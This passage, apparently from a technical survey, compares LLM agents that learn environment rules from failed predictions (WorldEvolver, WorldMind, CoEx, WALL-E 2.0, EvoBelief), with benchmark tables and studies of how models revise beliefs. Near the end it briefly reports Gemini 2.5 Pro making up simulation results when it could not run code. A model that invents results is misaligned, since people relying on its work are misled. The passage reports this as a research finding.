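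Supporting evidence makes a rule even harder to remove. A rule that gains ten supporting observations while the memory holds five rules reaches a score of 3. If the environment then changes and the rule becomes false, removing it from a memory of fifty rules takes 150 net contradictions. The scores of rules learned early therefore rise quickly and fall slowly, which is a poor fit for an agent that works for months on a frequently redesigned website. A false rule can also prevent its own correction. If it leads an agent to stop trying to clean mugs, the agent won't see the successful cleaning that would contradict the rule.

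A fixed step size, or a score based only on recent observations, would avoid much of this. The published experiments were too short to show the problem at its worst. The longest input to the world model in the task tests was about 4,300 tokens, enough for perhaps a couple of hundred short rules at most.

### Filtering predictions by confidence

WorldEvolver withholds doubtful predictions because of a diagnostic test that Zhang and colleagues ran with Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google. A ReAct agent chose actions in recorded situations from Word2World, the prediction benchmark built by Li and colleagues. It received no prediction, a noisy prediction or the true next observation, and its score was the share of its actions that matched those of the "teacher" agent in the recording. Noisy predictions lowered the score below the score with no prediction, and true observations raised it. Any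 action that differed from the teacher's counted as wrong, even if it would have worked. The test therefore shows that predictions affect the agent's choices, but the score doesn't measure how many more tasks the agent would finish.

The filter computes its confidence score from the probabilities that the world model assigned to the tokens of its own prediction. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the score is their geometric mean:

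$$q = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36, and the cube root of that is 0.71.

Each probability measures how well a token follows the text before it, not whether the statement is true. Text environments also repeat the same phrases, so most tokens in a prediction are nearly certain whatever the fridge contains. Suppose a prediction has twenty tokens, nineteen with a probability of 0.999 and one, "apple", with a probability of 0.3. The score is 0.94, although the only token that matters is more likely to be wrong than right.

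The measured scores show the same gap. On ALFWorld, average confidence was 0.99, but the predictions' average word-level F1 was 0.76. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 0.98 and 0.61. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the score only to rank predictions, and they set extremely high thresholds. For one type of agent, these ranged from 0.999 to 0.999999, depending on the backbone and the environment. At 0.99999, a twenty-token prediction with a single doubtful token passes only if that token has a probability of at least 0.9998, so the apple prediction would fail.

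The score is rough even as a ranking. In pairs of predictions, the more confident one had the higher F1 66 percent of the time on ALFWorld and 70 percent on ScienceWorld, where guessing would give 50. The model can also assign a high probability to a false token, and retrieved memories can raise that probability. In one ALFWorld task, the agent tried to take a second soap bottle from a garbage can. The search returned a successful pickup of another soap bottle, and the world model predicted that this one would succeed too, but the game returned "Nothing happens." The filter also needs token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

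### What the memories added to prediction

The prediction tests used Word2World's recordings of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The two memories started empty and filled up as the test went on. This table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the real observation exactly, with ALFWorld first in each cell and ScienceWorld second:

| World model's memory | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-31B |
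|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 / 0.4 | 1.6 / 0.6 | 2.7 / 7.6 |
| Rules only | 7.5 / 2.7 | 2.0 / 0.9 | 6.7 / 13.3 |
| Past transitions only | 47.2 / 34.7 | 34.9 / 28.9 | 56.3 / 56.7 |
| Both | 52.9 / 51.6 | 37.0 / 29.8 | 56.4 / 62.0 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the stored transitions. The rules that WorldEvolver derives from its mistakes added 17 points for Gemma-4-26B on ScienceWorld, but between 0.1 and 6 points in the other five cases.

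Some of the gain from transitions probably comes from the model learning ALFWorld's phrasing, which exact match requires and five real examples show. For Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, exact match rose from 3.6 to 52.9 percent, while a measure of similarity in meaning rose only from 68 to 80 out of 100.

With one retrieved transition instead of five, WorldEvolver's exact-match score on ScienceWorld fell to 15.9 percent, about the same as the 14.9 percent for a version of RAWM, an earlier system that also retrieves one transition. On ALFWorld, WorldEvolver with one transition still scored 40.1 percent, against 20.1 percent for the RAWM version.

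Zhang and colleagues also wiped both memories at the start of every recorded episode. Gemma-4-26B's score on ALFWorld fell from 52.9 to 43.9 percent, so most of the helpful information there came from earlier in the same episode, for example when the agent went back to a cabinet. Its score on ScienceWorld fell from 51.6 to 20.7 percent, so the world model depended much more on earlier episodes there.

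### What they added to finished tasks

The improvement in predictions led to a much smaller improvement in task completion. The researchers tested two kinds of agent, ReAct and ReflAct, on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks. Before each action, ReflAct writes a sentence about where it stands in relation to the goal. Each agent had five attempts at a task and passed if any succeeded.

| Backbone and agent | ALFWorld, no world model | ALFWorld, WorldEvolver | ScienceWorld, no world model | ScienceWorld, WorldEvolver |
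|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | 23.9% | 26.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | 26.1% | 27.6% | 42.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 49.3% | 50.7% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 50.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

The largest gain was seven tasks out of 90. With GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger model, WorldEvolver helped in two settings and hurt in the other two. No difference in the table is large enough to rule out chance. Allowing five attempts also hides some losses. On the first attempt at ALFWorld, the ReAct agent with Gemma-4-26B completed 19.4 percent of tasks with WorldEvolver and 22.4 percent without it.

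In a version that showed the agent every prediction, wiping the memories before each task lowered the Gemma agents' success by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The memories still lasted through the five attempts at each task, so the small drop means that lessons from other tasks added almost nothing to success, even though they had greatly improved predictions on ScienceWorld. One reason is that the agents changed their draft action on only 5 to 17 percent of the steps where they received a prediction, depending on the agent and the environment. Another is that an agent can recover from many bad predictions once it sees the real result.

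The evidence for the confidence filter is more consistent. Success was higher with the filter in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 7.5 points. Without the filter, GPT-5.4-mini did worse with WorldEvolver than with no world model in three of its four settings.

A version of Imagine-then-Plan that can look up to five steps ahead hurt performance far more. It cut GPT-5.4-mini's success with ReflAct on ALFWorld from 50.0 to 30.6 percent, a loss of 26 tasks. This loss is much larger than any gain from WorldEvolver, and it fits the earlier calculation that a strong agent can do worse by following a weaker simulator.

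### WorldMind: writing a rule only when something contradicts

If an agent records a lesson for every difference between prediction and outcome, its memory will fill with trivial lessons. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests WorldMind in simulated homes. WorldMind writes a rule only when the outcome factually contradicts the prediction. In a single reply, the agent writes its action and the state it expects to result. It skips the prediction if the target object is out of sight and its location is unknown. After the action, a language model summarises the real state, and a judge compares the two descriptions. The judge is instructed to assume a match unless they directly conflict. For example, "I am holding the apple" conflicts with an empty hand, but a prediction about the fridge door and an observation about a knife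 count as a match because they have no object in common.

In WorldMind, when a prediction conflicts with the outcome, the language model looks for the cause and writes a rule. For example, if the agent predicts that it will place an object on a distant table and the simulator rejects the action, the rule might be to go to the table first. WorldMind also keeps a second kind of note, a short workflow from each successful episode. Before acting, the agent retrieves the two notes closest to its current goal.

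Ren and colleagues ran WorldMind on two benchmarks of 250 household tasks each, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat. With GPT-4.1-mini, it completed 49.2 percent of EB-ALFRED and 50.8 percent of EB-Habitat, compared with 41.2 and 41.6 percent for ReAct. The gains on EB-ALFRED were smaller with stronger models:

| Backbone | Without WorldMind | With WorldMind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 64.0% |
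| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2% | 76.0% |

The gain for Gemini was two tasks out of 250.

Ren and colleagues tested each kind of note alone, with two backbones on both benchmarks, and notes from successes gave a higher success rate than rules from prediction errors in all four cases. They nevertheless credit the error rules with most of the improvement in completed tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini on EB-ALFRED, for instance, the agent completed 48.8 percent of tasks with success notes alone and 46.4 percent with error rules alone. With GPT-3.5-turbo on the same benchmark, it completed 42.4 percent with error rules alone, below the 44.4 percent it completed with no notes.

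The judge appears to be essential. In a separate test on three groups of EB-ALFRED tasks, with partial credit for completed subgoals, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 45.0 without any memory and 58.9 with the full system. Without the judge to check its lessons, the system scored 33.9, lower than with no memory.

WorldMind was also sensitive to what it stored. On the basic group of EB-ALFRED tasks, the full system scored 63.0 and ReAct scored 55.3. Replacing a fifth of the stored notes with false ones lowered WorldMind's score to 46.7. Shuffling the order of the tasks gave scores from 53.3 to 73.3, a spread more than twice as wide as the gain over ReAct.

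### CoEx: a description of the situation that the agent can revise

When an outcome differs from the prediction, an agent often needs to update its description of the current situation rather than learn a general rule. In *CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025), a planner sets one subgoal at a time, such as "find the soap bar", and an actor agent tries to carry it out. The planner works from a belief state with two parts. One part is a Python program that tracks the agent's location, what it is holding and where it has seen each object, and it updates after every action. The other part is text that a language model updates after each subgoal. The model first answers questions about whether the subgoal succeeded and whether anything surprising happened, then rewrites the status and a list of learned facts.

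CoEx compares the intended subgoal with the result and does not predict individual observations. This keeps the overhead low. The actor uses about 70 percent of the tokens, and the two steps that update the text use about 12 percent.

One ALFWorld episode shows what such a system can and can't learn from failure. The task was to put two soap bars in the garbage can. The actor confused a soap bottle with a soap bar, and the belief state recorded the confusion. The planner then sent the actor to places it hadn't searched, and it found both soap bars on a toilet. Several attempts to take the first one failed, and the belief state recorded that "Agent was unable to take soapbar 1 from toilet 1" and that some condition might not be met. The planner switched to the second soap bar, and the actor dropped the soap bottle it was carrying and picked up the bar.

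The bottle was probably the obstacle, because an ALFWorld agent can hold only one object. The recorded fact gave the first soap bar as the cause. It still helped by making the planner try something else, but it would mislead an agent that reused it in another task. The one-object limit may also explain why WorldEvolver's agent failed to take a second soap bottle in a task that called for two.

With GPT-4o-mini, CoEx completed 93.3 percent of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 61.9 percent for ReAct. Kim and Hwang's table lists a higher score, 95 percent, for WALL-E, an earlier system that first collects episodes and learns rules from them, although they call CoEx's result the highest. On 20 text adventure games from the Jericho collection, CoEx finished five and ReAct two. CoEx made more progress than ReAct in nine games and less in three.

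These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the revisable belief state, because CoEx also splits planning from acting. The test meant to measure CoEx's design compares it with a different system, HiAgent, instead of a version of CoEx with one part removed. The Python memory also takes preparation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it from example recordings and Kim and Hwang then corrected it by hand.

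### WALL-E 2.0: rules that run as code

A language model can follow its own expectations instead of a rule written in plain English. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns rules into Python functions. Its world model predicts only whether an action will succeed, on the grounds that the next state mostly follows from that. If a function's result differs from the language model's prediction, the system uses the function's result and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent revises its action.

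The rules come from comparing predicted and real results. A language model reads recent transitions and writes rules such as "making an item fails if no table is nearby". It also builds a graph of which materials each item requires and another of where objects are, then translates the rules and graphs into code.

A pruning step follows. If $D_r$ is the set of past wrong predictions that rule $r$ would have corrected, the system looks for the set of rules $R$, with at most $l$ members, that corrects the most mistakes between them:

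$$\max_{R,\;|R| \le l}\; \Big|\bigcup_{r \in R} D_r\Big|$$

The system adds rules one at a time, each time choosing the one that corrects the most mistakes not yet covered. Suppose that, of ten wrong predictions, rule A corrects six, rule B corrects four of the same six, and rule C corrects three others. The system keeps A and C and drops B, because A already corrects the same mistakes. Whether a rule is kept depends on the errors it fixes, whereas in WorldEvolver its chances depend on how many other rules the memory holds. But the count leaves out correct predictions that a rule would make wrong, so a rule that is too broad can still score well.

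Zhou and colleagues tested WALL-E 2.0 on Mars, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Its designers change the rules so that ordinary knowledge misleads the player. In some versions, for example, cows shoot arrows. Agents earn about one point of reward for each achievement. WALL-E 2.0 averaged 6.7 points, compared with 4.6 for ReAct and 5.5 for IfR, an earlier language-model agent that writes its rules in plain English. The paper's abstract describes these improvements as gains in success rate, but they are gains in reward. After four rounds of learning, WALL-E 2.0 completed 98 percent of the 134 ALFWorld tasks.

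Removing parts of the system on Mars gives the clearest evidence in this group that learned rules, and not prediction alone, make the difference:

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 3.6 |
| Agent with a language model as world model, no learned rules | 3.8 |
| Agent with the rules in its own prompt, no world model | 5.5 |
| Agent with the rules in the world model | 6.7 |
| The same, without pruning | 1.5 |

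Adding a world model without learned rules barely improved performance, and keeping every rule the language model wrote gave worse results than using no rules. The learned rules also worked much better when the designers changed one thing about the game than when they changed several. When terrain, survival rules and crafting requirements all changed at once, the reward fell to 1.3, compared with 0.7 for ReAct.

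## Deciding which learned rules to trust

WALL-E 2.0 scored lower with all the rules its language model wrote than with no rules, so an agent needs a way to choose which of its lessons to trust. The choice is hard because an unexpected result usually has several possible explanations. In the compound example from the EvoBelief paper, an agent's backbone predicts that compound X is stable up to 120 °C, but a sample that the agent heats to 100 °C decomposes. The temperature, the heating time or the vessel may be the cause. If the cause is the temperature but the agent stores a rule that blames the vessel, it will overheat the compound again in another vessel and avoid a good vessel in later tasks.

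EvoBelief (Wang et al., October 2026) records all three explanations and uses each one to make decisions only after further evidence supports it.

### Hypotheses about compound X

EvoBelief's lasting record of how the environment works, which is separate from its notes on the current situation, starts empty and holds hypotheses of the form

$$H := (C \wedge A \Rightarrow Y)$$

which means that if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, the observable result $Y$ follows. For compound X, $C$ might be that the flask holds the compound, $A$ heating it above a certain temperature, and $Y$ decomposition. The system stores each hypothesis with the range of cases its evidence covers, a way to test it, and the observations for and against it.

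A failed prediction or a knowledge gap that affects what the agent should do next can prompt a new hypothesis. The failure must show in the environment's response, because the agent's summary could be wrong. The system also ignores commands that failed for technical reasons, such as formatting errors.

### Tests that can fail

Evidence can come from ordinary work, as when the agent happens to heat compound X in a later task and records whether it survives, or from an experiment. Experiments use up some of the agent's limited actions for its task, so EvoBelief runs one only if at least two plausible outcomes would lead to different next actions, no trusted rule or available reading settles the question, and the agent can set up the test.

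Before an experiment, the system fixes the result that each rival explanation predicts. Suppose the first sample spent an hour at 100 °C in a steel vessel. The agent could then choose among these tests:

| Test on a fresh sample | If temperature is the cause | If heating time is the cause | If the vessel is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour at 70 °C in steel | Survives | Decomposes | Decomposes |
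| One minute at 100 °C in steel | Decomposes | Survives | Decomposes |
| One hour at 100 °C in glass | Decomposes | Decomposes | Survives |
| One hour at 100 °C in steel | Decomposes | Decomposes | Decomposes |

If the sample survives an hour at 70 °C, the result supports the temperature explanation and is a counterexample to the other two. Repeating the original hour at 100 °C would not help choose between the explanations, because all three predict the same result, and EvoBelief gives none of them credit for it. If the heater never reached 70 °C or the reading was ambiguous, the test is inconclusive and does not count for or against any explanation.

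### How a hypothesis becomes a rule

One good test still doesn't let a hypothesis guide ordinary decisions. EvoBelief commits a hypothesis to the lasting record as a trusted rule only when

$$N_{\text{ep}}(S) \ge \tau_{\text{ep}} \;\wedge\; N_{\text{bind}}(S) \ge \tau_{\text{bind}} \;\wedge\; N_{\text{test}}(S) \ge \tau_{\text{test}}$$

Here $S$ is the set of observations that support the hypothesis, and the three counts are of the distinct episodes, bindings and independent tests in $S$. A binding is the particular set of objects that a rule applied to, such as one batch of compound X. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds before running any benchmark. A rule needs support from at least two bindings in at least two episodes, and at least one supporting case must be independent of any decision that the hypothesis influenced. In DiscoveryWorld, where each task is one long episode, one test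 on a new case is enough if the system fixed its prediction beforehand.

Several further restrictions stop the system from counting the same evidence twice. Ten readings from one experiment make one test. The event that suggested a hypothesis can't commit it alone, and a success that the agent achieved by following a rule adds no new support for that rule. (In WorldEvolver, by contrast, every supporting observation raises a rule's score.)

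Suppose an agent sees one batch of compound X decompose at 90 °C. It may trust the rule that heating above about 80 °C decomposes compound X only after the rule holds again in a later episode with a different batch. It can't apply the rule to other compounds until it has evidence from them.

Two supporting cases are a modest requirement. A false hypothesis with a 30 percent chance of passing any one test by luck has a 9 percent chance of passing two independent tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that environments with random effects would require statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

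### Narrowing, demotion and retirement

Suppose a later batch survives 90 °C because the agent heated it under nitrogen. EvoBelief narrows the rule to the cases its remaining evidence supports, such as heating in air, and rechecks the commitment condition. If only one of the supporting batches was definitely heated in air, the narrowed rule fails the condition and the system demotes it. A demoted rule keeps its evidence but can't guide decisions, and one more supporting batch could restore it. The system retires a rule only when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

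A counterexample can also be false. In Plant Nutrients, a DiscoveryWorld task, seeds grow only in soil with the right nutrients, and the game doesn't show which plots contain a seed. An early version of EvoBelief discarded a correct rule because nothing had grown, even though the soil may not have contained a seed. That version completed none of six trial tasks. The revised version counts a bare plot against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed, refilled the soil and waited a set time.

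### What a trusted rule changes

At each decision, EvoBelief's language model proposes an action and predicts its result without seeing any learned rules. A program then finds the trusted rules whose conditions hold for the objects at hand, and only those rules can change the prediction. The rule about compound X changes the predicted result of heating to 100 °C from success to decomposition, so a lower-temperature route now ranks higher. The same rule applies when the agent has to analyse the compound rather than make it, so the agent rejects gas chromatography, which runs too hot, and uses liquid chromatography.

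Compound X is hypothetical, but the experiments include a similar case. In ALFWorld, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 had to put a cool mug in a cabinet. It held the mug at a countertop, across the kitchen from the fridge. Without learned rules, the agent predicted that "cool mug 3 with fridge 1" would work, read "Nothing happens", and did not recover within its limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief had formed the rule that cooling works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. It formed this rule while cooling bread in task 74 and confirmed it with lettuce in task 76. With this rule, the agent walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

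### Results on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with four other agents on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks. Frozen WM is the matched control, which has the same agent and the same predictions but no learned rules. ITP-I, a version of Imagine-then-Plan, looks ahead with a world model that its builders trained beforehand and that doesn't change at work. In half of the runs, every agent also had a memory that added up to four transitions from earlier episodes to its input. Each agent attempted each task once. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

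| Method | ALFWorld, Haiku 4.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | ScienceWorld, Haiku 4.5 | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without memory** | | | | |
| ReAct | 33.6 | 46.3 | 55.6 | 41.1 |
| ITP-I | 29.9 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| WorldEvolver | 35.1 | 61.9 | 52.2 | 65.6 |
| Frozen WM | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| EvoBelief | 66.4 | 76.1 | 64.4 | 71.1 |
| **With memory** | | | | |
| ReAct | 45.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
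| ITP-I | 35.1 | 40.3 | 47.8 | 42.2 |
| WorldEvolver | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| Frozen WM | 57.5 | 55.2 | 47.8 | 58.9 |
| EvoBelief | 68.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 72.2 |

EvoBelief scored highest in all eight comparisons. ITP-I, which looks ahead with a world model that never learns from its mistakes, scored 2 to 13 points below plain ReAct, which doesn't look ahead, in all eight. Adding the memory reduced EvoBelief's lead over Frozen WM on ALFWorld from 24 to 11 points with Haiku and from 31 to 22 with GPT-5.4, probably because past transitions supply some of the same information as the rules. With the memory, EvoBelief led WorldEvolver by only about 4.5 points in three of the four columns, which could be due to chance.

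The ALFWorld gains came from a few basic rules. The GPT-5.4 agent without memory ended up with eight, which covered going to a place, taking, putting, opening, cleaning, heating and cooling. The rule that going to a piece of furniture reveals what is there accounted for 221 of the 304 decisions that the rules changed. Across the four ALFWorld runs, more than 80 percent of the decisions that used a rule came in a different type of task from the one where the system had confirmed it.

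These gains came with better predictions. On 1,500 recorded ALFWorld transitions not used for learning, EvoBelief's predictions of what would change had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for Frozen WM and 0.73 for WorldEvolver. On ScienceWorld the scores were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.67. WorldEvolver's learned knowledge therefore made these predictions slightly worse than having none, although WorldEvolver was the best of the three at predicting whether a ScienceWorld action would work.

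Learned rules can't explain most of the gain in ScienceWorld. Without memory, GPT-5.4 completed 16 more tasks with EvoBelief than with Frozen WM, but trusted rules guided only 14 decisions across all 90 tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent's experiments, which took 424 actions. An experiment can help by making the agent look at something relevant, even if it produces no reusable rule. The system also had fixed safeguards for task milestones and irreversible steps, and the published comparisons don't isolate their effect.

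### Rules that change without warning

MiniGrid, a small grid game, tests whether an agent can drop a rule that used to be right. The agent has 24 steps to find the key that opens a locked door, enter the next room and lift a box. The red key matches the door's color but never works. In each run of 40 episodes, the blue key works for the first 20 and the green key for the rest, and the agent isn't told about the switch.

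Wang and colleagues built three versions. MG-R has only the misleading red key and the switch. MG-C adds that the box lifts only when the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty. In MG-M the key merely unlocks the door, and the agent has to put the key down and try the door again to open it. These are the percentages of episodes that agents with Haiku 4.5 completed before and after the switch:

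| Method | MG-C before / after | MG-M before / after | MG-R before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen WM | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 48 / 50 |
| WorldEvolver | 0 / 0 | 7 / 17 | 20 / 27 |
| EvoBelief | 62 / 95 | 78 / 82 | 83 / 78 |

In one MG-C run, EvoBelief learned in episode 6 that the blue key opens the door, and the rule guided its plans through episode 20. After the rule failed in two separate episodes, 21 and 22, the system stopped counting the evidence from before the switch, however much there was. The agent completed a task again in episode 24, and an experiment in episode 26 confirmed a rule for the green key.

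EvoBelief also outperformed Frozen WM on layouts that Wang and colleagues had not used while building the system, completing 69.6 percent of MG-C and MG-M episodes compared with 1.3 percent. With the names of all colours and rooms swapped around, the figures were 80.8 and 7.1 percent.

Without active experiments, EvoBelief's success on the development layouts fell from 79.2 to 0.4 percent, the same as without learned rules. In a separate test, the system learned rules but never acted on them, and it still completed 57.1 percent of episodes, compared with 69.6 percent for the full version. Much of the benefit therefore came from the experiments themselves, which often brought the agent most of the way to the box.

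Wang and colleagues report that the commitment condition made almost no difference. The agent completed 68.3 percent of episodes when a rule could guide decisions after its first supporting case. In MiniGrid the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a second case adds little. The test does not show whether the condition would help in a noisier environment.

The *STALE* benchmark (2026) tests a related ability: whether agents that remember facts about a user notice when a new observation has made an old memory invalid.

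### Finding a law in Reactor Lab

In Reactor Lab, a DiscoveryWorld task, the agent has to tune a reactor to within 2 Hz of a hidden resonance frequency. The frequency depends on one measurable property of a crystal, and the formula differs from task to task, so the agent can't get it from general knowledge or memory. The formula is linear in the Normal tasks and quadratic in the Challenge tasks.

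In one Normal task, the system fitted the formula $f = 104.99c + 107.25$, where $c$ is a spectrometer reading. It predicted 3,309.5 Hz for a crystal it had not yet tried, and the reactor started at 3,310 Hz. The experiments in that task also ruled out 18 rival formulas.

With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 Normal tasks and 7 of 12 Challenge tasks. ReAct, WorldEvolver and DiscoveryWorld's own agent, Hypothesizer, completed none. In five of EvoBelief's seven failures, the relevant property was a radiation reading with random background noise, and the system confirmed no formula. This shows how much it depends on clean measurements.

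In Plant Nutrients, where the hidden rule is a category instead of a formula, EvoBelief completed 75.0 percent of Normal tasks and 83.3 percent of Challenge tasks. The best baselines completed 50.0 and 75.0 percent, so EvoBelief led by three tasks and one task, respectively.

### Hand-built parts and the price of experiments

The language model does less of this work than the term "self-improving agent" suggests. For each benchmark, Wang and colleagues wrote an adapter, a program that turns observations into the hypothesis format, sets up the tests, determines what counts as evidence and plans with the trusted rules. In ALFWorld, code reads the state of the room, lists the alternative actions and calls the model only twice per decision. In Reactor Lab, code fits the formulas to the measurements. The baselines had no such code, so the gap between 83 percent and zero reflects the whole system,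 including the programmers' knowledge of what form hypotheses take in that environment. Such knowledge also mattered in Plant Nutrients, where the first version failed and fixing it required knowing how seeds behave in that game.

Experiments took a varying share of the agent's actions:

| Benchmark and backbone | Tasks | Experiments | Actions spent on them | Decisions guided by trusted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
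| ALFWorld, Haiku 4.5 | 134 | 0 | 0 | 707 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 90 | 54 | 424 | 14 |
| MiniGrid, Haiku 4.5 | 240 | 458 | 1,051 | 886 |
| Reactor Lab, GPT-5.4 | 24 | 96 | Not reported | 209 |

In MiniGrid, experiments used about 4 of the 24 steps in an average episode, with most of those steps taken in the early episodes. In Reactor Lab, experiments could use up to 208 of the 320 actions allowed per task. EvoBelief still used fewer actions overall than ReAct, about 169 per Normal task compared with 320, because it finished most tasks while ReAct continued until it had no actions left.

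All these experiments happened in the agent's working environment. That was harmless in a game, but for real systems Wang and colleagues suggest explicit risk limits or human approval.

### Testing rules in a separate copy

An agent can avoid the risk by experimenting in a copy of the environment. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach on World of Workflows, a benchmark of company tasks in office software, where actions have side effects that the software doesn't report. (A harness is the program around a language model that manages its input, tools and memory.) After each training task, a language model looks for signs of a hidden rule. Another agent then tests the suspected rule in a fresh copy, using up to 50 actions, and the system stores the rule only if the test supports it.

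In one task, the agent registered six pieces of equipment, and the grader reported that an item entered at $10,500 had a stored cost of $12,575. The model guessed that the software raises costs above $10,000. The testing agent then entered items at $9,000 and $10,000, which the software stored at $10,850 and $12,000. The software multiplies every new cost by 1.15 and adds $500, with no threshold. The first guess was wrong because the grader stops at the first error and had not checked the cheaper items.

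Requiring more supporting cases might not have caught this mistake, because any number of items above $10,000 would have supported the guess. Only an item below the supposed threshold could have shown that it was wrong.

Across four backbones, the testing agent ran 64 checks, which took between 13 and 19 actions on average. It accepted 50 hypotheses unchanged and 8 after revision, and left 6 unresolved. Gao and colleagues compared the 54 rules that remained after merging duplicates with the benchmark's hidden rules. They found 49 fully correct and 5 with conditions that were too broad or too narrow.

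They also measured the effect of testing rules. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the backbone, the agent completed 80 percent of 20 test tasks whether or not it had tested its rules. But it obeyed company policy throughout in 95 percent of tasks with tested rules and 85 percent with untested ones. This comparison bears directly on the value of testing a rule before using it, but the evidence is weak because the difference is two tasks in a single run.

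### Whether language models revise beliefs unaided

In EvoBelief, code decides whether to trust or drop a rule. Whether this is necessary depends on how well language models weigh evidence themselves. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In 68 percent of the analysed runs, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 71 percent they never updated a belief. Only 26 percent of the runs included a belief revised because a result had refuted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. Of the variation in success that their statistical model accounted for, the choice of harness explained 1.5 percent and the language model's reasoning ability explained 41.4 percent.

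Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses alone can't fix the problem, but they compared only ReAct and a standard tool-calling loop, neither of which keeps a separate record of beliefs. An agent that only plans may never write its beliefs down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that went from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never stated a belief and updated it.

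In a more controlled experiment, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models simulated organisms with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault to diagnose and repair. In the medium-difficulty set, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms but correctly diagnosed only 55 percent of them, so it could often compensate for a fault without finding it.

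Across all seven models, 24.1 percent of the experiments the agents chose could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, slightly more than the 19.2 percent expected from random choice. The agents still came across such evidence in 91 percent of the sessions where it was available, but they diagnosed only 30 percent of those correctly.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models a complete log of experiments and two possible faults. When the log also listed what each fault predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right fault 88 to 100 percent of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 percent. This supports writing down each rival's prediction before a test, but a language model may get those predictions wrong. In EvoBelief's Reactor Lab, a program calculates the predictions from the fitted formulas.

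The models also had trouble recognising an uninformative result. When two faults predicted almost the same reading, most models chose the numerically closer prediction, and accuracy fell to between 30 and 53 percent. EvoBelief's "inconclusive" verdict guards against this error.

Models can also give up a belief too easily. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. They then withdrew the priority. The models answered correctly 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7 percent of the time when it should have stayed the same because the original candidate also had the highest score. Writing out brief reasoning first raised the lower figure to 74.5 percent. An agent that made the same mistake with its rules would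 discard a well-supported rule after losing one piece of evidence, whereas EvoBelief recounts the remaining evidence.

Newer models may need less help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' stated probabilities with exact calculations by Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability on new evidence. The models did badly without reasoning, but with reasoning Gemma-4-31B matched the exact calculations in an invented protein-identification task. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but matched the exact calculations once it could use Python.

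Filbry and colleagues argue that strict belief-updating harnesses may no longer be necessary, though they would still keep an explicit record of beliefs. In the protein task, however, the models received exact formulas for how each type of protein's properties vary and how each measurement depends on those properties, so they could calculate how likely a result was under each hypothesis. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such formulas, and Gogleva's experiment shows that models often fail when they have to work out for themselves what each hypothesis predicts.

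*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the language model but keeps a strict format. Its agent maintains several rival causal models, each with its own variables, links and equations. The agent picks the experiment on which the models disagree most and records every model's prediction before running it. It rejects a revised model that explains the latest result but contradicts an earlier one. On DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of invented physical laws, this raised GPT-5.5's success rate on a single attempt from 7.3 to 56.4 percent, with 24 percent fewer experiments. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 1.9 to 38.1 percent, with 30 percent fewer experiments.

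## Storing what was learned in notes, skills or weights

Even a rule that passes every test has no effect unless it reaches the policy. A lesson can reach the policy through records that the agent adds to the model's input, through a program that the agent can call, or through the model's weights, which only training can change.

Take the kitchen where the sink cleans only with the tap on. The lesson could take any of these forms:

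- a text note, such as "Turn on the tap before cleaning at the sink"
- an example, meaning the recorded steps of a cleaning that worked, which the agent retrieves when it next holds a dirty mug
- a skill, meaning a short program that walks to the sink, turns on the tap and issues the command
- training data for a second, smaller model that writes hints for the agent
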